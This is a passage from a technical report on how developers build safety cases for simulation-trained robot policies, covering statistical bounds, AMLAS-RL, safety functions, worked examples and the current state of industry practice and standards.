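Tangri and Calliess use a similar inequality to compare a simulator with the real world. In their version, small differences build up over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a difference of 0.1% in the effects of each action can change the expected cost by about 10% of its maximum. The inequality is correct when applied to two tasks, but it is rarely useful. If D is 1%, the bound for the sink task is 1.01%, about a hundred times the bound for the rack task. Showing that D is as small as 0.01% would probably take at least as much work as testing the sink task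 directly.

A limit on ratios is sometimes more practical. If no kind of attempt is more than K times as common in the new task as in the old one, and each kind is equally dangerous in both, then

rate of harm in the new task ≤ K × rate of harm in the old task.

For example, one family may use wine glasses five times as often as the test homes did. If nothing else differs, K is 5 and the bound rises to one harmful event per 2,000 attempts. This adjustment could work for many changes on the first rung of the ladder of related tasks, and for some on the second. But it fails for the sink if the new task involves wet china sliding against steel, which never happened in the rack tests. No value of K covers a situation that had no chance of occurring before. Dejavu has the same limitation, since it can't assess actions that the old policy never takes.

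The developer could instead make a claim about a whole family of tasks. If 60 tasks drawn at random from a list of household requests all pass a fixed test, the rule of three suggests that at most 5% of the tasks on the list would fail it. But the claim doesn't show which tasks would fail or cover requests that aren't on the list.

Hsu and colleagues calculated a separate bound when they changed their robot's task. In their simpler simulated rooms, they added a requirement that the robot face a particular direction at the target. With 1,000 Lab rooms, the guaranteed success rate fell from 87.6% to 75.7%, and the guaranteed rate of collision-free attempts fell from 91.1% to 88.4%. Although the rooms and robot were the same and the change would look minor to most people, the researchers had to train and test the robot on the new task before they could guarantee anything about it.

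## How does transfer evidence fit into a safety case?

A safety case has to argue from evidence, such as test results and statistical bounds, to the claim that a robot is safe for a stated use. Researchers at the University of York helped write two frameworks for this: a short argument for RL systems, and a longer process for machine learning in general that a York team later adapted to RL.

### The York argument

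Bragg and Habli set out their argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which a claim branches into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence. The top claim is that the RL system is acceptably safe. Before arguing for it, the developer has to define "acceptably safe", the system and its environment. The argument then covers every condition the system could be in:

1. The system is in a safe configuration.
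2. When it changes its behaviour in response to rewards and costs, the change introduces no new hazard.
3. If it can't change safely, it can move safely into a fail-safe state.
4. The fail-safe state is itself safe.

Bragg and Habli had in mind a system that keeps learning while in use. If engineers freeze a policy after training, its behaviour changes only when they install a new version, so the second claim becomes one about updates.

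Simulation supports the first two claims by letting the system learn where its mistakes harm nobody. Bragg and Habli acknowledge that differences between the simulated and real environments often complicate this. They also leave the evidence for all four claims to others, so their argument specifies where simulated results belong but not how good they have to be.

### AMLAS and its version for RL

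The longer process is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues wrote mainly for models that learn from labelled examples (*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, 2021). Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL (*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, 2025). Both versions have six stages, and each stage produces part of the safety case.

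| Stage | What the developer has to show | Where simulation enters for an RL policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements the learned component must meet, and in what environment | It doesn't yet |
| 2. Requirements | That engineers can build and test to these requirements | Violations can become costs in training |
| 3. Data | That the training and test data suit the requirements | The simulator generates the data |
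| 4. Learning | That the chosen model passes the developers' own tests | Training and internal tests |
| 5. Verification | That it also passes tests by people independent of the developers | Further tests, which the developers haven't seen |
| 6. Deployment | That the whole robot meets the requirements, and continues to in use | Tests of the policy together with the rest of the robot |

The third stage changes the most for RL. The developer has to justify the simulator and the plans for using it, rather than approve a fixed set of data. The simulator must reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness), and produce inputs like those the deployed robot will receive (relevance). Training must also cover enough different situations, and repeat them where necessary (balance).

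In the fifth stage, the developer must show that the test platform adequately represents the robot in operation. Hawkins and colleagues include this claim but explicitly leave it undeveloped. For simulated tests in the sixth stage, they require evidence that the simulator represents the real environment. They warn that some properties, such as friction that changes with wear, are very difficult to simulate and need tests with real hardware. The 2025 version of AMLAS by Paterson and colleagues keeps the claim about the test platform and still lists RL as future work.

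### A worked example of AMLAS-RL

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate their process on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, collide with an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo. The developers ran 1,000 tests. The verification plan added 500 general tests and 250 that started the vehicle close to the obstacle.

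| Measure | Developers' tests | General verification | Starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.9 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Collisions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in the general tests but missed two of them when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the third stage. The example shows why the verification team should look for difficult situations instead of repeating the developers' tests.

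It also shows how evidence can fail to match a requirement. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the table gives averages. If half the missions spent 2 steps in unsafe zones and the other half spent 30, the average would be 16, even though half the missions broke the limit. The success rate is also too close to its limit to be convincing. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would score 60.2% or better in 1,000 tests about one time in twelve.

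Imrie and colleagues ran all of these tests in a simulator, which they assumed captures the vehicle and its environment perfectly. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot and to address how to produce evidence for a policy trained in simulation. AMLAS-RL therefore makes simulator validity part of the argument, but doesn't yet show how to establish it. This gap matters more if the safety case relies on the policy's own behaviour.

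### Relying on safety functions

Hawkins and colleagues note that backup from components that don't use machine learning can reduce what the developer has to prove about the learned component. In the extreme case, the developer gives the policy no credit for safety, assumes that it might command anything, and argues that the safety functions would still prevent harm.

For the warehouse robot, a scanner could stop the wheels when someone comes too close, while a separate controller limits the arm's speed and force. The safety evidence would come from tests of the scanner, the brakes and the controller. Evidence that the policy transfers to a new task would mainly show that the robot is useful, because it would complete the task and seldom trigger a stop.

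*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a robot with a similar design. A large pretrained model helps the robot navigate from a written instruction, and a separate safety module, or shield, can replace the proposed actions. In 18 real attempts with the shield on, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. With the shield off, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of attempts. The success rate was lower than in simulation, so imperfect transfer made the shielded robot less useful but did not cause it to collide.

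If the shield made no difference, the chance of all five collisions occurring with it off would be only about 2%. But 18 shielded attempts without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to 15%, so a safety case would have to rely mainly on the mathematical verification of the shield. The verification covered 77.1% of the module's possible inputs and assumes that the safety sensors are correctly calibrated.

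Even a safety case built on safety functions can implicitly depend on the policy. For example, if an emergency stop fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the policy needs it once a day, the stop fails about once in 27 years. If the policy transfers badly to a new task and needs the stop 20 times a day, the stop fails about once every 500 days. A developer who gives the policy no credit has to assume that the stop will be needed at least 20 times a day.

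### Where safety functions run out

A stop is only useful if stopping is safe. A wheeled robot that loses power stays where it is, but a two-legged robot may fall on someone, because it stays upright only while its balance controller is running. Engineers may have trained that controller in simulation, as Agility Robotics did for Digit. The safety case then has to rely on a learned policy to keep the robot upright, or to lower it safely before the power goes off. This falls under the third claim in the York argument, that the system can reach its fail-safe state safely.

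Loads cause a similar problem. If the robot drops a 15-kilogram tote from a height of 1.5 metres, the tote hits the floor at about 5.4 metres per second, however slowly the arm was moving. A gripper that stays closed when the power fails would prevent this, but it could also keep someone's fingers trapped.

If a home robot is carrying a pan of hot oil when a child runs up, an immediate stop may leave the pan within the child's reach. Moving the pan away and putting it down would be safer, but this requires the robot to recognise the danger, find a clear surface and keep the pan level, none of which a speed limit can do.

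Some acts are dangerous at any speed. A robot could gently hand a toddler a knife, or put a dishwasher tablet in a cup that someone is about to drink from. Limits on speed and force wouldn't prevent either, because the movements are the same as for a spoon or a sugar cube. Kim and colleagues classify hazardous instructions and misunderstood goals as problems of semantic safety, which they distinguish from physical safety.

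*HazardArena* (2026) tests this kind of hazard on a real arm controlled by π0, with 100 trials for each combination of model, training condition and instruction. One hazardous act is inserting a utensil into a power strip. The researchers removed the physical danger but kept the images and instructions that drive the policy. On an unsafe instruction, they counted a trial as a success if the robot completed the hazardous act, and separately recorded trials in which it began the act but stalled. Better transfer can make this kind of harm more likely, since a less capable policy may be safe only because it can't get the utensil into the power strip.

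Relying on safety functions alone is therefore more plausible in a warehouse, where trained staff work around a wheeled robot that carries closed totes, than in a home with knives, hot pans and children.

### Crediting the policy

For the remaining hazards, the developer has to argue that the policy itself behaves safely. Evidence from simulation depends on the assumption that the simulator is valid. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) says that in one common form of safety case, an assumption that needs explicit justification becomes a side-claim, with its own argument and evidence. One reason to do this for VLAs is that a small difference in the image can make the model misinterpret the situation and act unsafely, so safety guarantees from simulation don't automatically hold on a real robot (*Vision-Language-Action Safety*,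 2026).

The side-claim should state what the simulator is supposed to predict. In ManiGuard's tests, the same simulator predicted success rates well and violation rates very poorly, so the claim "the simulator is valid" would have held only for success rates. If the developer uses simulation to estimate how often the policy breaks a safety rule, the claim must be about that rate, for that policy and task. If the developer uses it only to find failures that engineers then reproduce on hardware, it is enough to claim that the simulator can produce the relevant kinds of failure, even if their frequencies are wrong.

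High success on unfamiliar tasks doesn't establish either claim. Kim and colleagues count reliability and robustness as evidence of safety only if researchers connect them to, for example, reducing a hazard or avoiding an unsafe state.

### From the rack to the sink

Suppose a developer has a strong safety record for putting plates in a rack (task A) and wants to claim that the same policy is safe for putting them in the sink (task B). "The policy tested on task A is safe on related task B" is too vague to defend. A more precise version might be:

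*Policy version 12, moving cool, undamaged plates from the table to an empty sink, in homes without young children and with all safety functions active, causes a dangerous event in at most one attempt in 10,000.*

A dangerous event here means a broken plate or unsafe contact with a person. The argument could have six supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The developer has identified the hazards of the sink task. | A new hazard analysis, observation of people using real sinks, and a simulated search for failures |
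| 2. The safety functions still control collisions and crushing. | Existing test records, plus new measurements at the sink |
| 3. The policy picks up and carries plates as safely as it did for the rack. | The record from task A, plus a comparison of its movements in both tasks |
| 4. The policy lowers and releases plates safely in the sink. | Real trials, including the situations that caused failures in simulation |
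| 5. The simulator can reveal the important failures at the sink. | Matched real and simulated attempts, with the same safety rules and thresholds |
| 6. These conditions continue to hold in use. | Monitoring, inspections and records of software versions |

The second claim needs new measurements because the arm could trap a hand against the rim of the sink, or a counter might hide someone from the scanner. The third claim could be false even though the robot starts with the same plate on the same table. The instruction is an input to the policy, so asking for the sink could change how the robot grasps the plate as well as where it takes it.

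The record from task A can still reduce the amount of new testing, because the developer can divide the risk into two parts:

rate of dangerous events in B ≤ rate while picking up and carrying + rate while lowering and releasing.

Suppose the third claim holds and the developer has 30,000 attempts at task A without a dangerous event. By the rule of three, the first rate is at most 0.01%. If the developer also has 300 real attempts at the sink without one, the second rate is at most 1%. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the total is at most 1.01% with at least 90% confidence. Nearly all of this total comes from the new part of the task, and it is about a hundred times too high to support the claim.

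More evidence about the rack would hardly change this result. The developer could run far more attempts at the sink, accept a much weaker claim, or make the new part less dangerous. Requiring plastic plates would remove most of the risk from breakages. Keeping people away from the sink while the robot is working would help less, because someone could still cut a hand on a shard afterwards.

### What would defeat the argument?

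A defeater is a fact that would undermine the argument even if all its evidence were accurate. Listing the likely defeaters in advance shows which evidence the developer would have to replace.

| Defeater | Claims affected | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| New contacts, such as wet china against steel or a glass already in the sink | 1, 4, 5 | Measurements of friction and breakage, real trials with these materials, and new matched simulations |
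| New bystanders, such as a visiting toddler | 1, 2, 6 | A new hazard analysis and detection tests with child-sized dummies, or evidence that the robot reliably stays off when a child is present |
| A retrained policy | 3, 4, 5 | Real and simulated tests of the new version |
| A changed simulator | 5, and any simulated results used for 1 or 4 | New simulations of the matched attempts, compared with the stored real results |
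| Worn gripper pads | 3, 4, 5 | Inspections and real trials with worn pads |

If the simulator changes but the policy and robot stay the same, the real half of each matched pair remains valid, and the developer only has to repeat the simulated half. Retraining the policy takes more work because it invalidates both halves.

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) explains that even a small change in the training data can affect a model unpredictably, so current practice would require a full new assessment after retraining. Picardi and colleagues propose "transfer assurance", in which developers keep the parts of the safety case that the change doesn't affect and reassess the rest, but they don't yet have a method for this partial assessment. Freezing part of a network doesn't show which parts of the safety case are unaffected,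 because the retrained part can use the same visual features to choose a different movement.

Picardi and colleagues also use the safety case to decide what to monitor. For example, if a speech recogniser's safety case relies on the assumption that speakers are adults, the system should detect when a child is speaking. When a monitor detects that an assumption may have failed, people assess the effect on the safety case and can then restrict how the system is used, retrain the model, or update the argument. The table-clearing robot would need a way to detect a visiting toddler, but Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that changes in complex inputs such as images are difficult to detect.

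Software can help trace the effects of a change. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) attaches searchable tags to the argument and expresses each piece of evidence as a measurement or logical formula, so that a query can highlight the evidence a change has made invalid. The paper's example is camera-based emergency braking for a factory vehicle. For the sink argument, tags could record the policy version, simulator version, task and type of home behind each result. But a query can only find dependencies that someone recorded, so it might miss the effect of a new dish soap on friction.

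### Can a developer argue for anything?

A sceptic could object that transfer evidence makes it easier to justify a decision the company has already made. If the launch date is fixed, the people writing the safety case have a strong incentive to look for evidence that supports launching. They can choose the simulator that gives the best result, loosen the threshold for a violation, or exclude difficult homes from the claim. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe policy 5% of the time. If the developer runs ten independent versions of the test and reports only the best result, an unsafe policy has about a 40% chance of passing at least one.

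This objection is serious, and a neat diagram doesn't resolve it. Simulation may even make the problem worse, because trying another version of a test takes so little effort. A narrow claim can also mislead if the company sells the robot for uses the claim doesn't cover.

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to keep verification separate from development and to document how they did so. The more critical the model, the more independent the reviewers should be, which can mean using a different team or organisation. Keeping the test data secret from developers prevents them from fixing only the cases they will be tested on. In the AMLAS-RL example, targeted tests found a weakness that the developers' tests had missed. But this was an illustration by a single research team, so it is stronger evidence for using difficult tests than for using independent reviewers.

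Reviewers also need some control over the real-world tests. If they only run more scenes in the developer's simulator, they may miss the same failures the developer missed, as they would have in ManiGuard's Clutter tasks. Agreeing on the tests, thresholds and number of attempts before seeing any results would make it harder for the developer to keep trying until something passes.

Monitoring a system in use can find problems missed before deployment. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the system's performance while it runs, from offline monitoring, which looks for wider changes that might make the original requirements unsuitable. They describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose deployment revealed hazards that the team hadn't identified during design. In one, the system classified a case correctly but marked too little of the tissue. The team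 then had to reconsider its original hazard analysis.

Monitoring exposes people to the robot while the evidence accumulates, and a company can ignore an unwelcome result. The safety case should therefore specify in advance which results would make the company restrict or withdraw the robot. The company should also track warning signs that occur more often than injuries, such as emergency stops, which Picardi and colleagues suggest monitoring. If the safety case assumes one stop a day and the robot makes 20 on its first day at the sink, the company can tell that the assumption was wrong without waiting for an injury.

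## What do developers and regulators do in practice?

*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, is one of the most detailed public accounts of how a developer can turn simulated tests into safety evidence, though it covers cars rather than household or warehouse robots. It describes the tools and procedures that NVIDIA recommends for vehicles ranging from cars with driver assistance to robotaxis. NVIDIA offers some of these tools to other companies. The document explains how to build a safety argument, but it gives example targets and no measured failure rates, so it doesn't show that any particular car is safe.

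### From a requirement to 60,000 hours

Most safety targets for automated cars are based on human driving. Fatal accidents happen about once every 1 million to 10 million hours of driving, depending on the region, and developers often aim for a tenth of that rate. By the rule of three, showing that fatal failures happen at most once per 10 million hours requires about 30 million hours of driving without one. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would take about 82 years to cover those hours.

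The framework also uses narrower requirements, each with its own target. Topan and colleagues give these examples.

| Requirement | Example target |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking works when the car turns across an oncoming car's path | Pass every variation of a standard test |
| No needless emergency braking at high speed | One failure per 10,000 hours |
| No collision likely to cause serious injury at an unprotected intersection | One uncontrollable conflict per 20,000 hours |
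| No camera errors that matter when changing lanes | One failure per 10,000 hours |

To support the intersection target with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 60,000 hours of driving without such a conflict. Those hours must also match the way customers drive, because a record made mostly on motorways provides little evidence about left turns in a city.

The requirement concerns only intersections, so the developer doesn't have to simulate all 60,000 hours. If a car spends 2% of its time crossing intersections, the developer can simulate just those 1,200 hours. A program then checks each simulated crossing for serious collisions, and people review the cases it flags. The program errs towards false alarms, because missing a collision is far worse.

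Meeting the overall target is still not enough, because the remaining harm could fall mostly on one group. In an example that Topan and colleagues take from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, a car has fewer accidents than human drivers but hits mostly pedestrians in high-visibility vests. A table-clearing robot could likewise have a low average injury rate but injure mostly toddlers.

Recorded driving also helps after retraining, which normally restarts the count of harmless hours. A developer can run the new software through the recorded situations in a simulator instead of driving another 60,000 hours. But the result depends on how accurately the simulator shows what the new software would have done.

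### Measuring the simulator's error

To check this, Topan and colleagues recommend that developers replay recorded real drives in simulation, keeping the vehicle, software and sensor inputs the same. Any difference between the road and the replay measures the simulator's error. For example, if the car passed 1.4 metres from a cyclist on the road but 1.1 metres away in the replay, the simulator was wrong by 30 centimetres in that encounter.

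The developer records these errors separately for each safety claim and repeats the check as the simulator and the software change. The check is close to the matched real and simulated attempts that a robot developer would need. The framework also uses Sim2Val, the control-variate method described earlier, to combine real and simulated results.

How realistic the simulator has to be depends on the claim. To look for needless braking, the developer can play recorded sensor data to the software and see whether it brakes, without simulating what the car does next. A test of turning at intersections needs a closed-loop simulation, in which the car's movements change what its sensors record and how the other drivers react.

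Recordings used for replay contain few dangerous moments, so engineers modify them, for instance by making another car arrive earlier or hiding it behind a parked van. The modified scene never happened, so there is no real outcome to compare it with. This is a concern because ManiGuard's simulated violation rates were far too low once conditions changed.

Replaying a log is also harder for a robot that handles objects than for a car, because the robot moves things in the scene and a car usually doesn't. If a plate slips a centimetre further in simulation than it did in reality, the images recorded after that moment no longer show where the simulated plate is.

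Car developers have rules for deciding when simulated evidence is credible. Topan and colleagues use the structure of two UN regulations, one on driver assistance and one on automated driving. Developers have to define what the virtual test is for, control the data and software versions behind it, and show that the software works correctly. They must then compare the simulation's outputs with real measurements, estimate the uncertainty, and judge whether the whole set of tools is suitable for the claim being made, so a simulator accepted for claims about needless braking isn't automatically accepted for claims about collisions.

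### What carries over to robots

NVIDIA (2026) describes Halos for Robotics, launched in June 2026, as an extension of its work on car safety. It says the two systems share development processes, tools and software foundations. For robots, the relevant safety standards are IEC 61508, on the functional safety of electronic systems, and ISO 13849, on the safety-related parts of machine controls.

Most of this concerns the computer that runs the safety functions. The robot's main processor has a physically separate section with its own power supply and clock, which should still be able to send a stop signal if the AI software has a fault. None of it depends on how well a simulation-trained policy has transferred.

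Much less of the evidence process carries over. NVIDIA's account of the robot system includes nothing like the 60,000-hour example or the replay of real logs, and NVIDIA says some of its supporting tools for robots are "not yet for safety applications". NVIDIA does use simulation for testing. Its Isaac Sim software can generate artificial camera footage to test a system that watches for people, but this tests the safety function, not the policy that moves the plates or totes.

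NVIDIA also runs an inspection lab, which checks how other companies have built its safety components into their products. The US accreditation body ANAB has accredited the lab, and NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes its reviews as independent. But NVIDIA benefits when products built on its hardware pass inspection. A separate organisation, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, has to issue the final certificate, which gives some protection against this conflict of interest.

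### What robot makers publish

Robot makers mostly describe simulation as a way to train and compare policies. When they make safety claims, they tend to cite the robot's body or separate protections.

1X makes NEO, a humanoid robot for homes. 1X (2025) describes a world model that generates video of what would happen if NEO made a given series of movements, and predicts whether the attempt would succeed. The company uses these predictions to choose between versions of a policy, because testing each one in varied homes would take too long. In 1X's technical report, the model's predictions were correct for 71% of attempts at moving objects between shelves, compared with 50% for guessing.

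Even a fairly inaccurate judge can help to rank policies. By 1X's calculation, a model that is right 70% of the time can pick the better of two policies with 90% reliability if their true success rates differ by 15 percentage points. Suppose the true rates are 60% and 75%, and the model misjudges 30% of successes and 30% of failures. Its predicted rates are

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%, and 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60%.

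The predicted order is right, but both predicted rates are too low, and the predicted difference is 6 points instead of 15. The same accuracy would be useless for measuring rare harm. If one attempt in 10,000 hurt someone, a model that misjudged 30% of attempts would predict harm in about 30% of attempts.

Without enough examples of failure, the 1X model produced videos biased towards success, in which objects sometimes moved into positions that made them easier to handle. The model also had trouble with objects it hadn't seen in training. 1X says it wants to deploy its policies safely, but the scores it reports measure task performance, not safety violations.

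Its safety claims for the robot are mainly about hardware. 1X's *NEO* lists a soft body, joints that can't pinch fingers, low-energy movements, and a head injury criterion below 250. This criterion, which comes from car crash tests, is the highest value of

(t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration of the head between t₁ and t₂)^2.5,

with time in seconds and acceleration in multiples of gravity. A value of 250 corresponds to about 49 g for 15 milliseconds. The specification doesn't say how fast the robot was moving or which part of it struck the head. A soft arm is a real protection, but it does nothing about a knife or a pan of hot oil in the robot's hand.

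Figure, another maker of humanoids, cites simulation mainly for training. Its article *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a walking policy trained on thousands of simulated robots with varied physical properties and transferred zero-shot to real ones. The company is unusually direct in saying that such a policy is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots". It relies on domain randomisation and fast motor torque control to help the policy work on real robots, and showed ten of them walking with the same network.

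Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* extends this to the whole body. One network, trained entirely in simulation with more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, keeps the robot balanced, while another selects the robot's movements using camera and touch-sensor data. In the main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher over four minutes without help. Figure says the balance network makes the robot move safely but gives no rate of falls or collisions, and a four-minute demonstration is far too short to estimate one.

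Figure bases its home safety claims for its newer robot, Figure 03, on foam over the pinch points, a soft covering, a protected battery and 9% less mass than the previous model. Like 1X's measures, these are ways to make an impact or a hardware fault less harmful, but they are not evidence of how often the policy will cause an impact.

Figure's former head of product safety has sued the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that it dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk and fired him days after he raised concerns about its robots. Figure denies this and says it fired him for poor performance, according to the newsletter The Rundown Robotics. The allegations don't establish that the robots are unsafe, but they show why it matters whether outsiders can examine a company's safety argument. Without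 that access, outsiders have only the two sides' accounts.

Agility used simulation to train the controller that keeps its warehouse robot Digit balanced, but its plans for protecting people centre on a separate system that detects them. Agility is building NVIDIA's safety computer and software into this system, and NVIDIA says the two companies will use the inspection lab before Digit's final certification. NVIDIA also says Boston Dynamics is a member of the lab, though membership doesn't mean that a company's robots have passed inspection.

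Google DeepMind searches for dangerous behaviour in generated video. Of these companies' uses of simulation, this comes closest to safety evidence about a policy, but it does not give a rate of harm.

None of these accounts is a safety case. The companies may have unpublished safety cases, so product pages and research reports are a poor basis for judging how much safety work they have done.

### What the standards ask for

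The rules for a robot depend on its type and where it works. ISO 10218-1 covers the safety of industrial robots, and its current edition came out in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks in places such as warehouses, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that fetch and carry things at home. A wheeled robot with an arm can fall under more than one of these standards, and the same model may need a different assessment when it moves from a warehouse to a flat.

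These standards focus on hazards and on protections such as stops, speed limits and the detection of people. ISO 3691-4, for example, includes physical tests in which cylinders represent a person's leg and someone lying on the floor. The truck must detect the cylinders regardless of its load or how its navigation software was trained. The verification methods in ISO 13482 also include practical tests and measurements.

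Simulated evidence has some use under this system. IEC 61508 lists simulation among its techniques for validating safety software, and ISO 13849 combines analysis with testing. A developer can therefore simulate thousands of sensor faults to see whether the stop function responds correctly. But these standards provide no general method for using a policy's simulated violation rate to prove that the policy rarely causes harm.

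An ordinary emergency stop doesn't suit a robot that falls over without power, such as Digit. A committee is drafting a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, which is reportedly planned for publication in 2028. Its requirements may change before then, so developers can't yet rely on how it treats simulated evidence. This gap matters because engineers can't easily test thousands of falls next to real people.

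China released a framework of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI in early 2026. One of its six parts covers safety and ethics. What counts as evidence will depend on the individual test standards within the framework.

### The EU's treatment of learned safety components

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and is more specific about machine learning. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. If such a system is part of a larger machine, the independent assessment covers only that system. The manufacturer must also make it possible to record the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year.

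The regulation leaves the manufacturer and the independent assessor to decide whether simulated results are good enough. The manufacturer could include them in the technical file alongside calculations and physical tests, but would have to persuade the assessor that the simulator is valid for that purpose.

This may affect whether developers rely on separate safety functions or on the policy itself to protect people. If a certified scanner and speed limit protect people, the network that moves the plates doesn't itself ensure a safety function. But if the developer argues that the policy can be trusted to keep a knife away from a child, the policy is arguably a learned safety component and would need independent assessment.

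The word "self-evolving" is ambiguous. It clearly covers a network that keeps learning in a customer's kitchen, but a manufacturer might claim that it excludes one frozen before sale. That exclusion would make little sense for safety, because a frozen network can still misread a scene that differs from its training data, and engineers may replace it with a new version every few weeks.

### Should a learned system carry a safety function?

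NVIDIA argues that safety systems will have to use AI as robots begin to work outside cages and in less predictable places. Its main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's ordinary sensors often mistake the cargo or the trailer's walls for obstacles, so the forklift moves very slowly or keeps stopping. NVIDIA proposes placing cameras around the loading area and using a learned system to track people there.

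When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the area, a separate controller mutes its onboard protection so that the forklift can work at full speed. The protection comes back on when someone walks in. A monitor also restores it after detecting a blocked camera, a lost connection or unfamiliar conditions such as dim lighting. TÜV Rheinland has inspected this as a safety concept, which is an earlier stage than a record of safe operation.

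The example makes a good case for learned perception. A simple scanner can detect that something is close, but not whether it is a wall or a worker. A household robot needs to make such distinctions even more, since it may have to treat a toddler differently from an adult and a carving knife differently from a spoon. Without learned safety systems, the policy itself would be the only protection against some of these hazards.

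The case against learned detectors is that their failures are hard to predict. Engineers can estimate how often a relay will stick and add a second relay in case it does. But a learned detector may miss the same worker every time she crouches in a dark jacket, and a second detector trained on similar images may miss her too. The monitor in NVIDIA's design can catch a blocked camera, but it might not catch the detector's mistakes in an ordinary, well-lit scene. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI for fault correction at the three highest of its four safety levels.

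The risk depends heavily on what the learned system is allowed to do. Suppose a forklift works inside a trailer at full speed with its onboard protection off, relying on cameras to detect people entering the loading area. If workers enter 20 times a day while the forklift is in the trailer, and the cameras miss one entry in 10,000, the forklift would work this way near a person about once every 500 days. If the cameras could only add stops, the onboard protection would still be on when they missed someone. A wheeled machine would then be no less safe than before, apart from the risks of stopping suddenly, but it would lose the speed that made the cameras worth installing.

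A learned detector is easier to test than a policy that handles objects. To show with 95% confidence that it misses at most one entry in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 entries without a miss. At one staged entry per minute, eight hours a day, that takes about two months. The entries would have to cover different people, clothes, postures and lighting in realistic proportions. Artificial footage can help find situations in which the detector fails, but the developer needs real people and cameras to measure the miss rate.

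Standards bodies are trying to decide what evidence should be enough. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety and AI, and a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed. NVIDIA is helping to write the specification and has a leading role in the work on IEC 61508. Its engineers have relevant expertise, but the company also sells the hardware that would run learned safety functions, so it has a commercial interest in what evidence the standards require.
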